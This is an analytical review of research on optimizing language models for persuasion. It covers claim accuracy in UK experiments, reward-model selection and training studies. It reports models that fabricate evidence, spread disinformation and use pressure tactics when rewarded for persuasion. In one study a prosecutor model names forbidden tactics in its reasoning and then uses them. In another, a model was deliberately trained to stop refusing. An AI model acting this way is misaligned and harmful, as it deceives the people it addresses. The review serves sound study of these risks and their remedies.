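Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract every fact-checkable claim from 668,823 messages that models had written in the UK experiments. It found 466,769 claims. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), with a short justification and links to its sources. The researchers counted claims rated above 50 as accurate, and 81% met that standard.

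To validate the method, two professional fact-checkers counted and rated the claims in 198 messages. Their average counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87, and their average accuracy scores correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.84. The two fact-checkers' accuracy scores correlated with each other at only 0.67, so GPT-4o's scores matched theirs at least as closely as theirs matched each other.

The validation has two weaknesses. All 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the professionals never checked the method on the Llama models' writing. The researchers also chose messages spread evenly from very inaccurate to very accurate, which produces a higher correlation than a random sample would. But if the software rates all claims too generously, the error should mostly cancel out when comparing selected with unselected replies.

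### Accuracy with and without selection

For the chat-tuned Llama models, selection added 1.15 claims per conversation, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 percentage points (95% interval 1.31 to 3.13). For the developer-trained models in Study 3, selection added only 0.32 claims, and accuracy fell by 0.30 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero (interval from a fall of 1.08 to a rise of 0.47). In the smaller Study 2, accuracy for the developer-trained models fell by 1.20 points, also indistinguishable from zero.

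Adding claims increases the number of inaccurate ones even if the share that is inaccurate stays the same. Suppose a Llama conversation without selection contains five claims, 75% of them accurate, which is about what Study 2 found. Selection would then raise the number of inaccurate claims from 1.25 to about 1.67. About two thirds of that increase would come from the greater number of claims and one third from their lower accuracy. The number of accurate claims would also rise, by about 0.7.

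The accuracy comparison is a little less reliable than the comparison of opinions. A conversation without any claims has no accuracy score, so the Llama analysis covers only about 14,600 of 19,400 conversations. Selection affects how many claims a conversation contains, and so which conversations the analysis includes. The groups left to compare may therefore differ in ways that random assignment would otherwise have prevented.

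| Change | Difference in persuasive effect | Difference in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on successful conversations, chat-tuned models | +0.26 pp | +4.9 points |
| Selection, chat-tuned models | +2.32 pp | −2.2 points |
| Selection, developer-trained models (Study 3) | +0.80 pp | −0.3 points |
| Facts-and-evidence prompt instead of other prompts, GPT-4o (August 2024) | +1.85 pp | −5 points |
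| Same prompt, GPT-4.5 (Study 3) | +5.0 pp | −10 points |
| Same prompt, Grok-3 | +2.8 pp | −28 points |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 pp | −12.5 points |

Hackenburg and colleagues write in their abstract that the methods that increased persuasion also "systematically decreased factual accuracy". This is true of the prompt and of selection with chat-tuned models, but selection with developer-trained models increased persuasion without a detectable loss of accuracy. Larger gains in persuasion also don't always come with larger losses of accuracy. The prompt increased Grok-3's persuasiveness less than GPT-4.5's, but reduced Grok-3's accuracy almost three times as much.

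Newer models may lose less accuracy. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a persuasive chatbot made almost three times as many claims per message as the UK average, and 95.7% of them scored above the accuracy threshold. This result comes from one model at one time, and no selector was used, but it shows that a chatbot can be both dense with information and accurate.

### All the methods combined

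The 500 UK conversations with the highest predicted effects had an effect of 15.9 pp, compared with 9.4 pp on average, but they were much less accurate. They averaged 22.5 claims each, compared with 5.6 overall, and 30% of those claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% overall. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

Hackenburg and colleagues do not separate selection's share of the 15.9 pp, but a rough sum suggests it is small. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o reached 11.76 pp without selection, and in Study 3 the facts-and-evidence prompt was about 3 pp more persuasive than the average of the eight prompts. These add up to about 14.7 pp, and selection increased that model's persuasive effect by 0.98 pp. The inaccuracy also seems to come mainly from the model and prompt. With the facts-and-evidence prompt, 38% of the March 2025 version's claims were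 inaccurate, compared with 22% with the other prompts.

### Whether the extra claims cause the gain

Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with a 0.30 percentage point increase in persuasion (0.23 to 0.38). The correlation between information density and persuasion was 0.77, but the interval is wide (0.09 to 0.99). Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that information density accounts for 44% of the explainable differences in persuasion among all their conditions, and 75% among those with developer-trained models. The pattern held when they used participants' ratings of how much they had learned instead of claim counts.

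This doesn't prove that making more claims makes a message more persuasive, because the researchers randomly assigned prompts, not numbers of claims, and prompts change much else about a message. The facts-and-evidence prompt also tells the model to lead with its most compelling evidence, explain abstract ideas through analogies and answer common misconceptions. Any of these could make a message more persuasive even if it contained no more claims.

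Prompts that produced more claims were not always more persuasive. In Study 3, a prompt to show that other people support the policy produced about 12 claims per conversation, compared with about four for the bare instruction to persuade, but it was 0.9 pp less persuasive. A prompt that let the model choose among strategies also produced about 12 claims, and it was 2.8 pp more persuasive than the appeal to other people's support.

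Even if the relationship were causal, it would explain little of the gain from selection. At 0.30 pp each, the 1.15 extra claims in the Llama conversations would add about 0.35 pp, or 15% of the 2.32 pp gain. The slope from the eight Study 2 prompts alone is about 0.38 pp per claim, which would raise that share to 19%. For developer-trained models in Study 3, the extra claims would account for about 0.1 pp of the 0.80 pp gain. The reward model must have selected mostly for something else, perhaps more relevant claims or better answers to what the person had just written. Nobody has published an analysis of how the chosen drafts differed from the rejected ones.

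In the expert study, Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three explanations for the link between the number of claims and persuasion, which their data can't distinguish. Each claim may add a little, more claims may raise the chance of including one the person finds convincing, or people may treat a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case. If people need only the one claim that convinces them, a good selector could choose a shorter message that contains it, but if they respond to the length of the list, a selector will favor padding.

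### Whether falsehood itself persuades

Selected replies might be less accurate because false claims are more convincing, or because models make more mistakes when they write more claims. Study 2 tested the first explanation directly. Some participants talked with the chat-tuned Llama 3.1 405B using the facts-and-evidence prompt, and others talked with the same model using a version of the prompt that told it to use fabricated information. The instruction to fabricate lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.51 percentage points. It did not increase persuasion, which was 0.73 percentage points lower (interval −1.74 to 0.28).

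The test is weak because the model hardly fabricated more than before. With about nine claims per conversation, a 2.5-point drop in accuracy is less than a quarter of one extra false claim. Even if a false claim were one percentage point more persuasive than a true one, the expected difference would be only about 0.2 pp, which is inside the interval. The result shows that telling this model to lie brought no benefit, but it provides little evidence about how persuasive lies are.

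Hackenburg and colleagues also compared conditions by how many claims they contained and how many of those were inaccurate. For the same total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate ones were never significantly more persuasive. In Study 3, replacing an accurate claim with an inaccurate one was associated with a loss of 0.30 percentage points (0.08 to 0.51) in persuasion. That is about as much as one claim added, so if these estimates are taken literally, inaccurate claims in that study added no persuasion.

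But these estimates also reflect differences between models. In the first conversations of Study 1, the same replacement was associated with a loss of 3.45 pp, far too much to be the effect of one false claim. Those conversations included very small models that were both inaccurate and unpersuasive for other reasons. In the expert study, however, the total number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion between conditions, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75%, so the inaccurate claims may also have been persuasive.

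*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that LLMs were very effective at convincing people of wrong answers to science reasoning questions. They became less persuasive when feedback showed participants that the model had often been wrong, though people still trusted unreliable models too much. Voters rarely get such feedback on political arguments. Overall, the evidence suggests that false claims can persuade, but not that they persuade better than true ones. If they don't, falsehood is mostly a by-product of optimizing for persuasion, and a sender could remove much of it without losing much influence.

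### Training on what persuades

Three recent papers trained models for persuasion, but none tested a selector that leaves the writing model unchanged. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) came closest because its training began with selection. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote pairs of sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts. GPT-4o mini played 20 audience members with different personalities, who chose between the two messages. The researchers then trained the writing model to imitate the winning messages. In a second version, the model also learned to predict what the audience members thought of each message.

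Another model, GPT-4o, checked messages written before and after training for harmful content. The table gives the share of the second version's messages with each problem.

| Problem | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
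| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Encouragement of harmful behavior in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, although the researchers had told the models to be truthful. The abstract reports these as relative increases, which makes them look larger. Its "14.0% rise in deceptive marketing" is Llama's change from 2.3% to 2.6%. The abstract also pairs the best gains with harms from other runs. In the elections task, the 4.9-point gain in votes comes from Llama, while the increases in disinformation and populism quoted with it come from Qwen.

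The harms didn't depend closely on success. When Qwen learned only to imitate winning sales pitches, its misrepresentation rate rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, but its sales barely increased. Llama's social media posts became more popular and less inaccurate. These results fit the idea that falsehood is often a by-product. Real people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the original model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, so the training had at least some effect outside the simulation. El and Zou did not make this comparison for campaign statements or social media posts.

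Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, found much more fabrication. Their models played the prosecutor in Old Bailey trials from 1674 to 1913, and each case had a fixed list of evidence. Another model played a juror and reported its belief in the defendant's guilt, on a scale from 0 to 1, after each of three arguments. Reinforcement learning rewarded the prosecutor for raising that belief. With an initially doubtful juror, training raised the average increase in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model, Qwen3-4B, and from 0.37 to 0.86 for Qwen3-8B. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

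False information, misrepresentation and pressure to change one's belief were among the tactics most strongly linked to success with the juror, which was simulated rather than human. Several legitimate tactics, such as logical argument, were also linked to success, but the reward did not distinguish them from the others. Some of the fabrication was probably not deliberate. As training went on, the models became worse at recognizing their own fabrications as false, even when asked outside the courtroom role.

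Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, tested their models on 835 Americans but did not measure inaccuracy or other harms. They first trained a Llama model on conspiracy websites to stop it from refusing requests to persuade. Further training on persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations. A final stage, which trained the model to favor more persuasive arguments over less persuasive ones, added 0.03, indistinguishable from zero, possibly because it reused the previous stage's data. Because the researchers had deliberately made the model misaligned, their experiment can't show whether training for persuasion causes misalignment.

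### Remedies, and a selector that penalizes inaccuracy

Wei and colleagues compared several ways to reduce misconduct by their prosecutor model. Explaining in the prompt which tactics were acceptable and training on example arguments without misconduct both helped at first, but the effects faded once they trained the model for persuasion. The model sometimes listed the forbidden tactics in its reasoning just before using them. Teaching it to recognize fabricated evidence made it almost perfect at that task but barely changed how it argued.

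A penalty in the reward worked better. It cut the number of misaligned tactics per trial by more than half, although the models gained much less persuasiveness than without it. Combining the penalty with guidance in the prompt and example arguments from a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, worked best. This reduced the smaller model's misaligned tactics by 72% while increasing its persuasion by 31%. For the larger model, the reduction was 61% and the increase was 49%. The penalty reduced threats and pressure more than falsehood. The same auditing model both set the penalties and measured the results, so some of the measured improvement may reflect misconduct that the auditor misses.

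A selector could use the same idea by subtracting a penalty for inaccuracy from each draft's score. The loss in persuasion depends on c, here the correlation between the scores and inaccuracy among the drafts. The selector can keep accuracy at the level of ordinary drafts by subtracting the part of each score that inaccuracy predicts. The standard deviation of the remaining scores is √(1 − c²) times the original, and the gain from selection is multiplied by the same factor.

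The UK results suggest that this reduction in the gain would be tiny. The share of accurate claims had a standard deviation of about 28 points across Llama conversations, so the loss of 2.22 points is about 0.08 standard deviations. If each conversation counts as one choice among 12 drafts, c is about 0.05. The true value could be several times higher, because drafts of the same reply probably differ less in accuracy than whole conversations do. But even at c = 0.3, the 2.32 pp gain would fall only to about 2.21 pp.

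Recognizing fabrications may also be more useful in a selector than it was in Wei and colleagues' training, because a selector can discard a draft that contains a false claim. Their model could identify a claim as false and still make it.

The harder problem is checking claims quickly and correctly. A typical Llama conversation in the UK experiments involved about 60 drafts with roughly one claim each, so checking them all would require dozens of web searches while the participant waited. Checking only the few drafts with the highest persuasion scores would require fewer searches. The checker would make mistakes, and selection would favor persuasive false claims that the checker missed. A sender who doesn't care about accuracy has little reason to do any of this, even if penalizing false claims reduces influence by almost nothing.
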